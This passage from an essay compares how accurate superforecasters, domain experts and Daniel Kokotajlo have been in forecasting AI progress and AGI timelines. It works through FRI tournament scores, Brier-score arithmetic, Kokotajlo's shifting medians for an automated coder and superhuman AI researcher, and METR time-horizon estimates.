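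The same commenter made three other points that Larsen's reply didn't address. One was that forecasting AGI requires knowledge of regulation and of how quickly businesses adopt new tools, as well as of AI research, and nobody has a proven record across all of these. A "domain expert" here may just be someone with a strong inside view, meaning a forecast built from their own model of how the thing works. This matters a great deal under the survey's definition of AGI, which requires cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, but less under the four-part test, which one system in one laboratory could pass. The superforecasters also got the size of the largest training run badly wrong, though that is the kind of business question where a good generalist ought to have an advantage.

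The commenter also accepted that poor benchmark forecasts count against superforecasters and in favour of people like Larsen and Kokotajlo, but asked how much. Suppose you start out thinking that the superforecasters are four times as likely as Kokotajlo to understand where AI is going. You then see a result that is five times as likely if he is the one who understands it. The odds are now 5 to 4 in his favour. Six independent results like that would make them nearly 4,000 to 1. But benchmark results aren't independent, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will miss most of them at once. The results are good evidence about that pace, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. I think this objection stands, though it weakens Kokotajlo's timelines less than his views on risk.

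The commenter finally argued that people who find no clear expert far too often conclude that they should trust their own view. If a subject is hard to check, everyone's judgement of it is less reliable, including your own. Several somewhat independent opinions are probably still better than one. The groupthink charge matters because pooling opinions helps only to the extent that they are independent. But people worried about AI also talk mostly to each other.

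Larsen had separately argued that people should defer less in general, because groups produce fewer new ideas when everyone copies everyone else. He accepted that this might make what people say less accurate on average. Losing some accuracy is reasonable in a debate, where others can correct you, but less so when you are choosing a career or writing a law. The commenter suggested arguing from your inside view while letting the outside view influence what you do. Larsen's case against deference also applies to deferring to Kokotajlo, so readers need evidence that his forecasts about AI have been better before replacing the superforecasters' dates with his.

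## Whose forecasts have been closer so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In September 2025, FRI published its study scoring the 2022 forecasts against those answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so people who expected little change did well on them.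 On the AI questions, expecting little change made forecasts less accurate.

### The AI questions

Four of the results were about what AI could do. Three were scores on tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

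| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| *Average probability* | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

FRI's summary gives no result for training costs, but GPT-4 had already passed the superforecasters' forecast for 2024, and their median forecast for 2030, about $100 million, now looks far too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies take in $100 million about every nine hours. Revenue doesn't measure the cost of a training run, but revenue this high makes it hard to believe that training costs will top out anywhere near $100 million.

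Experts may have forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters because they knew more, or just because they were optimistic about their own field. Climate experts' forecasts suggest some optimism. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Climate experts were also further off than superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen. In both fields, experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

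An earlier contest is better evidence that knowledge mattered. From 2021 to 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

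### How much one bad miss is worth

On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the correct outcome a probability of 8.6%, which is 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Their Brier scores are much closer together, at (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, for the experts and (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, for the superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups were confident that AI wouldn't win gold so soon, though the experts were slightly less confident.

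Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the results aren't independent, so the evidence is much weaker than that. Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would favour the experts, whose median date for the tournament's four-part "advanced AI" was 2046, about two decades after Kokotajlo's date for AGI. The study didn't score Kokotajlo's forecasts.

An accurate benchmark forecast is also compatible with almost any AGI date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But Epoch notes that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI late, if they doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter. Epoch sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

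FRI had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. It compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

### Kokotajlo's own forecasts

Kokotajlo has published many dates for several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AIs doing AI research make progress much faster.

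| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | about 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | during 2027 |

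Kokotajlo's most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that events were moving at roughly 65% of its pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average obscured the most important number. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up developers' work was only 17% of what they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. This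 is a serious objection, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating AI research. The blog acknowledged that revenue was at 80% of the prediction.

By August the authors had raised their estimate to 70–90%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they say their biggest error was about public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, and American companies' security was weaker than predicted. They judged that the scenario's "Coding Automation" chapter had described early 2026 well, and that the scenario had been about right on how far Chinese models lagged. The authors chose the measures and graded the predictions themselves. They also dropped some older predictions between February and August, so the new estimate is not directly comparable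 with the earlier 65%.

Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period and superforecasters' forecasts among the least accurate. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Todd's assessment is only partly independent, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility.

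### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," he wrote in a post that the Irish Examiner quoted. Comparing the dates alone understates the change, because his 2023 forecast was for automating nearly every remote job and the new one was only for coding.

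In April 2026 he moved that median about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons, both involving the time horizon. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this term for the length of the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months, down from his earlier estimate of 5.5. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate.

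The August update added a method that is easier to check. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define coding uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were:

- an uplift of 2 today;
- a doubling time of 5 months;
- an uplift of 20 for an automated coder.

The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo combined this with other methods and reached an overall median of November 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, but he used five partly because he was deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

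He changed his forecast again on 10 November because of a METR study of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and had access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On that guess, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, say this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

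Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model had put the probability of an acceleration this large by November at under 4%. That miss is as bad as some of the superforecasters' misses on benchmarks, and like them it underestimated AI progress. It also suggests that his main reason for forecasting later dates in 2025, that AI would do little to speed up research before full automation, was wrong.

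The new forecast relies heavily on METR's uncertain figures. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be negligible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the move towards earlier dates is right, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

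### What superforecasters have said since 2022

The best source on superforecasters' later views is FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey series that began in 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

AI has progressed faster than the panel forecast in several cases. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have helped. In mathematics, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially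 help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who was on the panel. He had expected faster progress than most of its members, but had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Those two forecasts came from experts, but superforecasters mostly gave similar answers. Where the groups differed in the late 2025 survey, experts usually expected more progress, but by spring 2026 this had partly reversed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos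 model.

Progress since then has probably made the 2028 date too late as well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At a 50% success rate, METR's headline measure, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

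The same spring survey asked about AGI, which FRI defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Their median year for this, assuming it happens, was 2047. The experts' median was 2050.

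Half of 80% is 40%, so superforecasters in effect gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, they gave it 13% by 2070, under a definition that also required AI to be a cheap substitute for human labour. The definitions and the forecasters differ, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless superforecasters also changed their minds. Their forecasts have moved a long way towards Kokotajlo's but are still about twenty years later.

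Much of that gap seems to come from their views on AI speeding up AI research. In a pilot study by METR (2025), superforecasters gave only an 18% chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast if AI could beat human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Experts gave 20.5%. Kokotajlo's dates depend on large accelerations of this kind.

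### Problems with the panel's questions

One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) originally reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will land between slow and moderate might expect 60% of the panel to choose slow and 40% to choose moderate. Their 40% is the share of the panel they expect to choose moderate, not the probability of moderate progress. According to comments under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised its report after a blogger called titotal explained the error. Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, so real sceptics had no scenario that matched their view.

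The AGI question avoids the first mistake by asking directly for the probability of a majority vote. But the answer is still a prediction of what the panel will say, and experts can disagree about whether a system qualifies as AGI long after it is built.

Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, has also complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made them sound too "bullish" about when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. By July 2026, the best AI systems were about level with superforecasters on the test, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

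### The forecasts still open

Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast about remote jobs reaches its median date in November 2027, and the deadline for his prediction of a superhuman AI researcher falls a few weeks later. If neither development has happened by then, that will count against him, but only moderately, since a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date. April 2030 will be a stronger test, because in August he gave a 90% chance that an automated coder would exist by then. Since August, his group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, as the group now urges, nobody will be able to score those forecasts properly.

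The superforecasters' 1% forecast for AGI by 2030 is also unresolved. If Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, they will get a Brier score of 0.98 and the AI experts, who gave 9%, will get 0.83. If he doesn't, both groups will score close to 0, which is perfect, and the result will be almost no evidence about which group understood AI better. In that case, someone with Kokotajlo's timelines who had said 80% would do much worse, with a score of 0.64.
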